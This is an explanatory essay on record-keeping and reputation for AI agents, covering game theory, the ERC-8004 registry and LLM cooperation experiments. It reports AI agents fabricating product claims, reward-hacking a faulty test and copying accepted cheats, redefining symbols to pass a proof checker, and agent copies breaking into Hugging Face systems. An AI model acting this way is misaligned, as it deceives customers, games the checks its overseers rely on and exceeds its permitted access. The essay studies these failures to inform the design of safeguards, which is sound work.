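# Keeping records of AI agents' conduct: what should be hard to erase or fake, and whether reputation should be for sale

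## How a record of past conduct makes honesty pay

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a general instruction and then plans and acts on its own to carry it out. It can buy data, book travel, write and run code, or hire other agents for part of a job. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and profits from it. Agents often deal with agents whose operators are strangers to their own, which leaves a buyer with little basis for trusting a seller. One remedy is a record, a set of stored entries about an agent's past conduct that a new partner can look up before dealing with it. An agent's reputation is what partners expect of it because of its record. A record-keeping institution is the set of rules and systems that determine who writes, keeps, reads, removes and transfers records. Credit bureaus and the seller-rating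 systems on shopping sites are examples that cover people and firms.

Agents need such institutions partly because nobody can watch them closely while they work. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of the economy in which agents transact at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight. When a system makes thousands of decisions in an instant, a person often has no time to step in. A record works after the fact, so it doesn't help the customer an agent has just cheated, but it changes what the agent can expect to earn from the next one.

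Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, ask whether an agent that has broken a contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted permanently. They also ask which kinds of record should be hard to erase or fake, and whether agents should be able to trade their records, which would create a market for reputation. They leave these questions open. They note that records can sustain cooperation, since later partners can see bad behaviour and punish it. But some of the theory they cite finds that erasing old entries can leave passing customers better off, or can stop customers from crowding onto a few agents with long, favourable histories. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records if the infrastructure is weak.

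### Why strangers cheat

The mechanism by which a record produces honesty is much older than AI, and economists usually explain it with the prisoner's dilemma. This is a game for two players in which each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were honest. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, use it as their model of a single trade. With illustrative numbers it looks like this, the seller's profit first and the buyer's second:

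| | Buyer is honest | Buyer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | 1, 1 | −4, 5 |
| Seller cheats | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

The seller earns more by cheating whether the buyer is honest (5 instead of 1) or cheats (0 instead of a loss of 4). The buyer faces the same choice, so both cheat and earn nothing, which in practice means that no trade takes place. Milgrom and colleagues write α for the cheater's gain (here 5) and β for the victim's loss (here 4). They require only that α be greater than 1 and that the two sides together earn less when one cheats than when both are honest.

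When players trade repeatedly, one who cheats today may earn less in later rounds. Players weigh those later earnings using the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply income that arrives one round later. With δ = 0.9, a profit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives in the next round and 0.81 if it arrives the round after that. δ is close to 1 for players who trade frequently and near 0 for those who expect hardly any further business. If the same two players keep meeting and δ is high enough, each can keep the other honest by playing tit for tat, which means starting honestly and then copying the partner's previous move.

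Strangers cannot do this, since the victim may never meet the cheat again. Milgrom and colleagues proved that honesty can still pay when the same traders rarely meet, provided everybody knows who did what. In their first theorem, traders change partners every round. A cheat's next partner cheats him in return while he plays honestly, and the punishment ends after that round. With the payoffs above, cheating brings an extra 4 today. In the next round the offender loses 4 instead of earning 1, a difference of 5, which at δ = 0.9 is worth 4.5 today. That is more than he gained, so cheating does not pay. The punisher is willing to punish because he profits from cheating the offender.

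The second theorem shows that honesty collapses without the information in a market with infinitely many traders, where no pair ever meets twice and no trader's conduct can affect his later partners, directly or indirectly. Because nothing a trader does today changes his opportunities tomorrow, he cheats whenever he can, as does everyone else. Honesty can survive such ignorance under some other ways of matching partners. The economist Michihiro Kandori had already found some of these, but he also found that minor disturbances could make honest trade break down. An AI agent on an open network may serve thousands of customers and see few of them twice, which puts it uncomfortably close to the position of the trader in the second theorem.

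### Medieval judges and merchant coalitions

Telling every trader everything would restore honesty, but it would be expensive in a large market. Milgrom and colleagues therefore looked for an institution that needed less information. They modeled it on the law merchant, the commercial code that private judges applied in medieval Europe, and they also use that name for the judge. Before a trade, each party may pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade. An honest trader whose partner cheated may appeal, at a cost C, and the judge awards damages, J. No police force enforces the award, so the cheat may refuse to pay. The judge then enters the unpaid judgment in a permanent record, and nobody trades honestly with the cheat from then on.

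Two features of this scheme matter for anyone designing a record today. First, only a trader who asked about his partner beforehand may appeal. Without that rule, traders would avoid the fee by leaving the checking to others, and cheats would go unpunished. Second, the record lists only unpaid judgments, so a merchant who broke a contract and then paid the damages has a clean record. The same rule could settle the question about the agent that broke a contract by accident, which would be blacklisted only if it refused to pay. This answer depends heavily on the judge, whom the basic model assumes to be honest and never mistaken.

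The third theorem gives the exact condition under which the scheme keeps traders honest. If f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay damages of J, and f(C) what it would cost him to pay a sum equal to the victim's appeal costs, then honesty is stable if and only if

(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The damages must take away at least the extra profit from cheating and be large enough to make an appeal worthwhile for the victim. They must not exceed the value of all the cheat's future trade (the expression on the left), or he would rather give up trading than pay. The condition can hold even with quite unfavourable numbers. In one case that Milgrom and colleagues work out, traders stay honest with δ at 0.9 even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, the fee takes a third of the honest profit, an appeal costs as much as three honest trades bring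 in, and half of any payment is lost on the way.

Historians dispute whether medieval merchants relied on such arrangements. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the great fairs on which the law merchant model draws. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, described a related institution, a coalition of eleventh-century Maghribi traders who shared information about their overseas agents, so that an agent's reputation was at stake in every dealing. This account is also contested. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, found no evidence of a closed coalition; the traders used reputation and the courts together.

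The theorems do not depend on the history, but the historians' work weakens the claim that records alone have ever supported long-distance trade. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because there is little besides records to rely on. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents do not yet have the legal identity and registration that let people and companies sue and be sued.

### The seller example

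The arithmetic is simplest when only one side is tempted to cheat. Suppose an agent sells its work to a stream of customers, each of whom hires it once and pays in advance. The agent earns 1 for an honest job and 5 for taking the money and delivering something worthless. Each later round is worth 0.9 times as much to the agent as the one before. Customers check the record, and none will ever hire an agent with an entry for cheating.

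Let S be the present value of all the honest jobs still to come after today's. The next job is worth 0.9, and the stream that follows it is again worth S, discounted by one round. So S = 0.9 + 0.9 × S, which gives

S = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

An agent's continuation value is the present worth of the income it can still expect, given its record. An agent that stays honest earns 1 today and has a continuation value of 9, while one that cheats earns 5 today and nothing afterwards. Cheating would gain the agent 4 and lose it 9, so it stays honest. If looking up a record is free, the law merchant's condition gives the same comparison, with δ/(1 − δ) equal to 9 and α − 1 equal to 4.

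The margin disappears if future jobs count for less. At a discount factor of 0.8, the continuation value is exactly 4, which only matches the gain from cheating, and at any lower factor the agent cheats. A record therefore does little to deter an agent whose operator plans to retire it soon. A record built up on small jobs is also poor security for a large one. An agent with 9 to lose will stay honest as long as cheating brings in no more than 9 above what honest work pays. If one job pays 12 for cheating and 1 for honest work, the agent gains 11 by cheating and loses 9.

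So far every act of cheating has ended up in the record. Suppose instead that it does so only with probability q, because some customers never notice and others do not bother to report. The expected loss from cheating falls from 9 to 9q, and honesty pays only if 9q is at least 4, that is, if

q ≥ 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

The threshold is the same for an agent that cheats on every job until it is caught. If q is 0.3, such an agent can expect about 13.5 in total, compared with 10 for an honest one. If q is 4/9, the two totals are equal. A record can therefore miss more than half of all cheating and still keep this seller honest, but if q is even slightly below 4/9, the record no longer deters any agent in the same position.

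Biologists arrived at a very similar condition by another route. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked how help among individuals who never meet again could survive natural selection. In their model one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. A donor who helps gains a point of "image score", and one who refuses loses a point. To derive the condition they reduced the score to good or bad, according to the donor's last action, and let two types compete: defectors, who never help, and discriminators, who help unless they know that the other player's score is bad. If q is the probability of knowing the other's score, cooperation can be stable only if

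q > c/b.

A player who refuses to help saves c now but loses b later whenever the next potential donor knows about the refusal, which happens with probability q. The players also need enough rounds for a bad score to affect how others treat them, on average more than (bq + c)/(bq − c). Few rounds are needed when information is good. For example, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and every score known (q = 1), an average of about 1.2 is enough.

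In both conditions, the probability has to exceed what an agent gives up now by behaving well, divided by what it gains later. The seller gives up 4 now and keeps 9 later. But q is the chance that somebody writes the entry, while Nowak and Sigmund's probability is the chance that the next partner knows the score. The difference is large in practice, because an agent with a bad entry can go on cheating every customer who does not check the record. Suppose that all cheating is recorded but only some customers read the record. The agent then earns 5 each round from customers who do not, and honesty pays only if at least eight customers in nine check. The law merchant's rule that only those who ask may appeal may therefore be useful, because it gives customers a reason to check.

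In simulations where about ten random onlookers saw each act, Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, but 47 per cent of a population of 50 and only 18 per cent of one of 100. Ten onlookers are a smaller share of a larger population, so word of mouth reaches less of a market as it grows, while a central record can still reach all of it. When players considered their own scores and ignored their partners', cooperation fell below 0.1 per cent. One weakness of the image score is that it is a first-order record, which counts only what the player did and not what the partner had done, so a player who refuses to help a known defector loses a point.

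All of these calculations assume that the agent cares about losing income, or that its operator cares and can steer it. That assumption may not hold for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents are built to optimise, but their makers cannot be sure what the agents are optimising.

### Four ways out of the punishment

The seller loses the 9 only if the bad entry survives, customers can pick it out, they believe it, and it stays with whoever cheated. An operator who wants to keep both the 5 and the 9 can try to make any of these four conditions fail.

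The most direct way to weaken a record is erasure, where an agent or operator chooses to have an entry about itself removed. Erasure lowers q, the share of cheating that stays on record. Suppose a system records 80 per cent of all cheating, well above the threshold at which honesty pays. If agents manage to delete half of those entries, only 40 per cent of cheating stays on record, and cheating pays again even though the system detects as much of it as before.

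Fabrication means adding entries about dealings that did not happen, or did not happen as described. An operator can bury one bad entry under a hundred invented good ones, or give a new agent a long, unearned history. A false accusation can also hurt an honest agent. If it costs the agent its 9 as surely as a true one would, anybody able to write entries, including the keeper of the record, can charge for making or withholding one. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to give honest traders bad records unless they pay a bribe. They showed that their system can survive some such threats, though they did not try to cover them all.

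In a restart, the entry stays in the record, but the agent abandons the identity (the name, key or registration) to which the record is attached and comes back under a new one with nothing against it. Its loss is then the cost of a fresh start instead of 9. In a sale, the operator hands over an identity with a good record, and the buyer can use a reputation that somebody else earned to cheat. Sale is the only one of the four that a designer might want to allow, since an operator who can sell a good record has one more reason to build it.

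### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

ERC-8004, a draft standard for keeping records of AI agents, is already in public use on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. It defines three registries, two of which have run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026 and are now on more than twenty networks, according to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026). The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, of the kind that marks ownership of digital collectibles, with a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's reputation goes with it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings, which anyone may leave except the agent's owner and the accounts that manage it. A rating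 consists of a number, up to two tags and, if the client wishes, a link to a fuller account that can include proof of payment. Readers have to work out any overall score themselves. The registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction, so a client cannot post from somebody else's address (Quicknode, 2026). Clients may revoke their own ratings. According to Ethereum's specification, nobody can delete the links and digital fingerprints stored on the chain, but Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. The Validation Registry is for work too valuable to leave to ratings. An agent asks a named validator to check a particular job, for example by running it again, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The developers have withdrawn this registry for rework, and in April Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026)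 listed it on test networks only.

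## Checking that records change what AI agents do

The seller in the example has 9 to lose, but the figure matters only if it affects what the agent does. That could happen in three ways. The agent may plan, working out that cheating on this job would lose it later ones. It may imitate people, since language models learn from text full of people protecting their reputations, and a prompt that mentions ratings may bring out similar conduct whatever the payoffs are. Or the operator may select, replacing or rewriting agents that lose business until those still running behave well, even if none of them has considered the future.

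While a record works, it is hard to tell whether an agent is planning ahead, imitating others or has been shaped by selection, but these agents behave differently when the record weakens. A planning agent starts to cheat once it can delete bad entries or knows that it is on its last job. An imitating agent may stay honest in both situations, then change its conduct because somebody reworded the prompt. An agent shaped by selection does not respond to the record from one job to the next, so the record affects its conduct only as fast as the operator replaces agents.

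### From selection to planning

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test that included selection. Twelve language-model agents each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, donors chose how much of their holdings to give to a recipient, who received double the amount, and no two agents met twice. The donor could see the share of holdings that the recipient had last given away, the share that the agent receiving that gift had given in the round before, and so on for at most three steps. The six richest agents then went on to a new game with six newcomers that had read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

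Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer over the generations, which in this game means they gave more. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents hardly changed, and GPT-4o groups declined. Two of the five Claude groups also failed. Their first generations gave away 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. When donors could look back only one step, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. Letting donors pay to destroy some of the recipient's resources made the Claude groups richer and the Gemini groups much poorer, because Gemini agents did so in 14 per cent of encounters. A designer can't assume that a rule tested on one model will work on another.

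The experiment does not show why the agents gave. They knew that the best-performing half would survive. The richest half did survive, and the newcomers learned from them. Selection favoured generosity in six of the ten generations in the best Claude run, but in only two in the best GPT-4o run. Every version of the experiment gave donors some record to read, so we cannot know what the agents would have done without one.

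Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, removed the selection and added the missing comparison. Their main game is Nowak and Sigmund's, in which a donor can give up c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b. The two then switch roles with new partners, and no pair meets twice. In some versions, using a system they call ALIGN, the recipient publishes a message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, and every later partner can read it. They proved that self-interested agents can sustain cooperation in this game if the discount factor is at least c/b, recipients publish messages, and the game has no known end. If everybody knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has a reason to give in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

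A planner therefore has a reason to cooperate in only one of four versions, the one with public messages and no fixed end. Zhu and colleagues ran eight models, with five runs for each setting. These are the shares of donor choices that were cooperative when the prompt described a game without end:

| Model | Type | No messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
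| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% | 60% |

Public messages raised cooperation in every model. The versions with a known last round do more to help explain why. In those versions, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even when recipients published messages, while some chat models kept giving at high rates. Cooperation also generally fell when the prompt stated a lower discount factor, most clearly among the reasoning models. Planners would behave this way, whereas the chat models that gave regardless look more like imitators.

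There are good reasons for caution about the planners. The prompt told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that messages about it would stay in a permanent log and might affect how others treated it. An agent told to book a flight has no such objective. The models' training data also very likely included textbooks explaining how cooperation breaks down, from the last round backward, when players know which round is last. The models could reproduce that answer without applying it to a real loss. The endless game was also short. An agent that never gave ended with a score of −4, so it had made only four choices as donor. Designers need more evidence than this experiment provides, because it shows only that these models can respond to a future loss when somebody spells it out.

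ALIGN held up fairly well against dishonest messages. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and accused everyone else, and with most models the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. But cooperation dropped sharply when agents could publish only a 1 or a 0 and nobody had told them which one meant good.

### Whether partners act on the record

In the seller example, honesty pays only if nearly all customers check the record and refuse cheats. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave agents a strong way to refuse partners. In their system, RepuNet, 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini described and scored one another after each encounter, passed on gossip, and decided which partners to keep. In a prisoner's dilemma, 93 per cent of choices in the last five rounds were cooperative,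 compared with 9 per cent without the system. The figures were 85 and 19 per cent in an electricity-saving scheme, and 98 and 17 per cent in an investment game. Each figure is an average of five runs.

Ren and colleagues described ten of the agents in their prompts as altruistic and ten as self-interested. The altruists cannot explain the result alone, since cooperation collapsed without RepuNet even though they were present. But they gave the others partners worth keeping, so the experiment does not show that a market of purely self-interested agents would get started. A second weakness matters more for dealings between strangers: most of the effect came from agents remembering their own partners, which an agent that meets each customer only once cannot do. When Ren and colleagues switched off gossip, so that agents knew only what they had experienced themselves, cooperation in the prisoner's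 dilemma fell by just three points, to 90 per cent.

Other tests suggest that language models are poor enforcers. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of sustaining cooperation, found reputation significantly less effective than repeated play. The models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history yet, when a record of cooperation should have the opposite effect. Adding information about how a partner's own partners had behaved made the results slightly worse, although a longer trace had helped in Vallinder and Hughes's game. The wording of the histories may partly explain these results.

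In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played experts and their customers over 16 rounds. The experts, like car mechanics, knew better than the customers what work was needed. Among experts instructed to value efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and skimped work but increased unnecessary work. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts because the customers did not punish them, and an agent that plans ahead will notice customers like these and cheat.

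### A penalty that merchants ignored

In the experiment closest to a working marketplace, losing reputation alone barely changed what the sellers did. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings for 30 competing merchants, using real catalogues. The merchants could invent attributes, such as "organic" or "fully waterproof", to win sales. Even with an instruction to be honest, fabrication rates under competition were 63 to 80 per cent.

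The platform in this simulation could not check the claims. It saw only complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a merchant's rating by

P = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ),

where D is the complaint rate, r the current rating between 0 and 1, and c the basic severity. The threshold τ forgives the number of complaints that an honest merchant would receive by mistake. The term λr makes the penalty heavier for highly rated merchants, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often about each lie. With λ at about 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a merchant with a perfect rating 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 per cent under a strong penalty with no threshold.

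Yang and colleagues tested whether the merchants responded by comparing four groups over six rounds, in 30 separate draws of the market, with each of four models. The first group faced no penalty. The second also faced no penalty but received a neutral note asking it to reflect. The third received the same kind of note and faced the penalty. The fourth faced the penalty and, whenever its rating had just fallen, received a note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its last change. The neutral note made no difference, and adding the penalty to it made almost none. Fabrication fell substantially only in the fourth group. When merchants in that group kept their note in memory, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

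Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, since they lied freely when lying carried no penalty. The design does not quite establish this, because no group received the specific note without also facing the penalty, so the wording itself may explain some of the honesty. That is plausible because other versions of the note, which either named honesty or appeared every round, made merchants honest even when lying carried no penalty.

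Even when the prompt explained in every round how fabrication would lower ratings and sales, fabrication stayed near 50 per cent, although many merchants wrote that they should correct themselves. A designer who reads an agent's stated reasons may therefore wrongly conclude that a record works. The note that did work belongs in the merchant's own instructions, which its operator writes, and an operator who profits from lying will leave it out.

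### Protecting customers without deterring anyone

A record can be useful even if no agent changes its behavior in response, because customers can take their business elsewhere. In Yang and colleagues' market, the penalty reduced the sales of merchants that kept lying. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that lets agents look up other agents, tools and data sources before using them and rate them afterwards. The paper tests Cairn's scoring on simulated agents with fixed habits, such as always lying, or answering correctly for a while and then always wrongly. None of these agents could improve to protect its score, so the simulation doesn't measure deterrence.

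A strict customer can spoil a record. Chard and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 1 means the system identifies every liar and accuses nobody else. The result was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with better scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused anyone below a fixed score, because agents that nobody hires produce no further evidence. In the seller example, one entry for cheating is conclusive, so customers can safely refuse the seller at once. But when a record consists of many uncertain ratings, some customers have to keep trying agents they doubt, preferably on small jobs.

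Tools and sources with poor reviews were also harder to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real entries by task, the tool or source that an agent had actually used appeared among the first five results 72 per cent of the time, but only 34 per cent if its reviews were mostly negative. Popularity was a poor guide to quality on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They had a language model judge three comments by each of 5,000 agents there, and the scores were almost unrelated to the agents' upvotes (a correlation of 0.03).

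People may respond to a record even if the agents among them do not. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) models populations of people, who adopt whichever strategy benefits them most, and artificial agents, whose strategy never changes. Everybody has a public reputation, good or bad. Agents that helped only those with a good reputation increased cooperation among the people. Agents that helped everyone reduced it, because people could then cheat and still receive help, and agents that never helped could destroy it. No actual people took part, but the result is a reason to worry about the lenient customers in the experts' market, because an honest agent that hires anybody, whatever their record, makes cheating more profitable for the rest.

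### When the record teaches agents to cheat

In the cases so far, an entry about misconduct has at worst had no effect, but it can also give other agents an example to follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

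Of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. For gpt-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent. Agents also cheated more after learning how the record worked. With nothing in the record to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

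Many agents still copied the cheat after it was marked as misconduct. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 per cent still did when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. Only 20 per cent of agents then cheated, compared with 82 per cent when the cheat was already labelled as accepted.

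Not every model copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. The habit was also fairly easy to interrupt by handing the work to a fresh agent. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

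Vaid's results show that a shared record can spread cheating, a harm that deterrence has to outweigh. They do not show that deterrence fails, because these agents had no future customers to lose. The shared record contained the cheat in working code, whereas a reputation entry may hold only a verdict. Vaid suggests that agents copied the cheat because the accepted label implied permission and the code supplied a method. If the method matters, a designer could publish the verdict and keep the details where only investigators can read them. Nobody has tested this on a reputation record, and Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat would stop the spread. ERC-8004 entries can link to a full account of a job, so they could spread methods in the same way.

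The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a research system in which a group of Google DeepMind agents was proving theorems, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in an unproven conjecture so that the conjecture became trivially true and still passed the checker. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs while browsing the library for good technique, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

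### A test with five kinds of record

Of these experiments, only Zhu and colleagues' can do much to separate planning from imitation, because it varied the length of the game and how much the future counted, and checked whether the agents' conduct changed too. Yang and colleagues can rule out that agents responded only to the penalty, but not that they responded to the wording of the note. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, selection, planning and imitation could all have affected conduct. A designer who wants to know why particular agents behave well has to test those agents with the instructions they will have when deployed.

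The seller example can serve as the game, with 1 for an honest job and 5 for cheating. After every round the game continues with a probability of 90 per cent, so that the future is a real prospect and not just a number in the prompt. Customers follow a script at first and refuse any seller with a cheating entry, unless an invented history misleads them. Every act of cheating goes into the record, where there is one, and no seller can restart under a new identity. The same agents then face five treatments:

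| Record | What the seller can do | What a planner would do | Result that shows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Cheat, gaining 4 at no cost | Cheating is already rare, so the test cannot show that a record helps |
| Fixed | Nothing | Stay honest, since cheating gains 4 and loses 9 | Sellers cheat about as often as with no record |
| Erasable | Try to delete a bad entry, succeeding 60% of the time | Cheat, since the expected loss is only 3.6 | Cheating returns towards the level with no record |
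| Forgeable | Invent past jobs, misleading one later customer in five | Cheat, for a total of 14 instead of 10 | Cheating rises, or customers hire known cheats |
| Saleable | Sell the identity with its record | Stay honest on the last job if a clean record sells for more than 4 | Buyers cheat more customers than the sellers' honesty spares |

The total of 14 in the forgeable treatment is 5 from the first customer plus 9 from later customers who believe the invented history, at an average of 1 per round. The saleable treatment needs newcomers who can enter only by buying an identity. It also needs some sellers who learn in advance which job is their last, as does the fixed treatment, for comparison. Experimenters have already let people trade reputations in a similar way.

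The main measure is the share of jobs on which sellers cheat in each round. The designer should also count customers' losses, how often customers hire sellers with and without a true bad entry, how many honest sellers lose work, and how many entries sellers delete or invent. After a reputation is sold, the designer should track the new owner's conduct separately. The designer should describe the method of cheating in some entries and record only the fact of cheating in others, to detect any copying of the kind that Vaid found. Agents in one market affect each other, so each market counts as one observation. Five markets are too few, since the 69 per cent for Qwen3 in Zhu and colleagues' game had a standard error of 24 points. The designer should decide before the test how large a difference counts as failure. Under one possible rule, an erasable record fails if it loses more than half of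 the improvement that the fixed record achieved.

Small changes to the test can then separate the three reasons for good behaviour. If the designer lowers the chance that deletion succeeds from 60 per cent to 30, the expected loss from cheating rises from 3.6 to 6.3, and a planner should become honest again, even though only one number in the prompt has changed. An imitator is more likely to react if the designer keeps every number but removes words such as "reputation" and "trust". To test for selection, the designer can run a series of markets with a record and another without, and after each market replace the lowest-earning half of the sellers with new ones that have the instructions of the more successful half.

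The designer should repeat the test with language models as customers, since scripted customers always act on the record. *SODE* (2026) describes a useful probe, a single prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, which varies what an agent can see of the stranger's past and, separately, whether the agent's own choice goes on its public record. An agent may use other agents' records well and still ignore its own. If cheating falls only in the markets where the designer replaces unprofitable sellers, the record is changing what operators do, and it won't deter an operator who can easily abandon an identity with a bad record.

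## Choosing what the record is attached to

An operator who can abandon a bad record has little to fear from it, so the designer has to decide what the record should be attached to. This is rarely a problem for people, since a person has one body and usually one legal name. But an AI agent is made of parts that the operator can replace one at a time. The record could be attached to the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it responds), the configuration (the model with its prompt, tools and memory), a single running copy, a cryptographic key, or the operator.

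An entry can help the next customer predict how an agent will behave, and it can deter cheating. To help with prediction, it should be attached to whatever produces the behaviour, but to deter cheating, it should be attached to whoever decides how the agent behaves and keeps the money.

### Five candidates

| The record follows | What an entry predicts | Who loses by a bad entry | After an update or a copy |
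|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Habits common to all agents built on the model | The developer and every operator using the model | New weights need a new record; copies share the old one |
| Configuration | How the same set-up will do similar work | The operator, until it changes a part | Any change starts a new record; exact copies can share one |
| Running copy | Little, once its task is over | Almost nobody | Every copy starts clean |
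| Cryptographic key | Little, unless the same operator and set-up are still behind it | The holder, until it makes a new key | The record continues, whatever changes behind the key |
| Operator | How carefully it builds and supervises agents | The operator, through all its agents | The record continues and covers every copy |

Attaching the record to model weights is too broad, because many operators use the same model. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, note that most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If one operator cheated, an entry against the weights would count against everyone else using that model, and that operator would bear only a small part of the loss. Some faults do come from the model, though. In Vaid's experiments, one model usually copied an accepted cheat, while another reported the faulty test every time.

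The configuration is the best guide to behaviour, and a seller can prove part of it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes sealed areas of a processor that can prove the code they ran matches an expected digital fingerprint. It is hard to decide how much change to allow. Changing one word of a prompt changes its fingerprint, and an agent's memory may change with every job, so a strict rule would wipe the record constantly, while a loose one would miss changes that matter. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that assigning a model a different persona can make its output up to six times as toxic. Operators may not know about a change, because companies that supply models over the internet often update them without notice.

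A running copy of a model is far too short-lived to attach a record to. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), about 700 agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The agents were parallel copies of models that OpenAI was testing. Giving each copy its own bad record would have deterred nobody, because OpenAI could have stopped those copies and started new ones with clean records.

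Xu prefers to attach the record to a cryptographic key, a secret number with which an agent signs its messages. An agent can make its own key as soon as it starts running, without a government or human sponsor, and anyone can check that later messages come from the holder of the same key. Xu wants other parties to sign statements about an agent's misconduct, and would let agents pledge their reputation as collateral for loans. Both ideas need keys that are hard to replace. A lender who accepts a reputation as collateral has no security if the borrower can default, make another key and quickly win customers again.

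A record attached to the operator deters cheating best because it puts more income at risk. Suppose one operator runs ten agents like the one in the seller example, and customers abandon all ten after a single entry for cheating. If one agent cheats, the operator gains 4 and risks 90, so a 5 per cent chance of an entry is enough to deter it. If all ten cheat at once, the operator gains 40, but any one of ten customers can expose it. A chance of about 6 per cent per customer is then enough, provided that they report independently, compared with 44 per cent for a single agent with its own record. However, one accident also damages nine agents that did nothing wrong, and an operator's overall record is a poor guide to any particular agent.

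### The argument that agents cannot have reputations

Hu and colleagues think the whole approach is mistaken. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Reputation is a loop. Others observe what somebody does and record it under a name, later partners act on the record, and the resulting gain or loss changes what that party does next.
2. The loop works only under eight conditions, which the table below lists.
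3. People meet these conditions because they have bodies, which last, suffer and cannot be copied cheaply.
4. Language-model agents fail them in four ways. They have no fixed boundary, since every part is replaceable. They have no consistent character, since a prompt can change it. They have no lasting memory of their own, since their weights stay fixed while they work and their operators can wipe whatever they store elsewhere. And they are not unique, since anybody with the files can copy them.
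5. Reputation therefore cannot govern such agents, and constraints set in advance should replace it.

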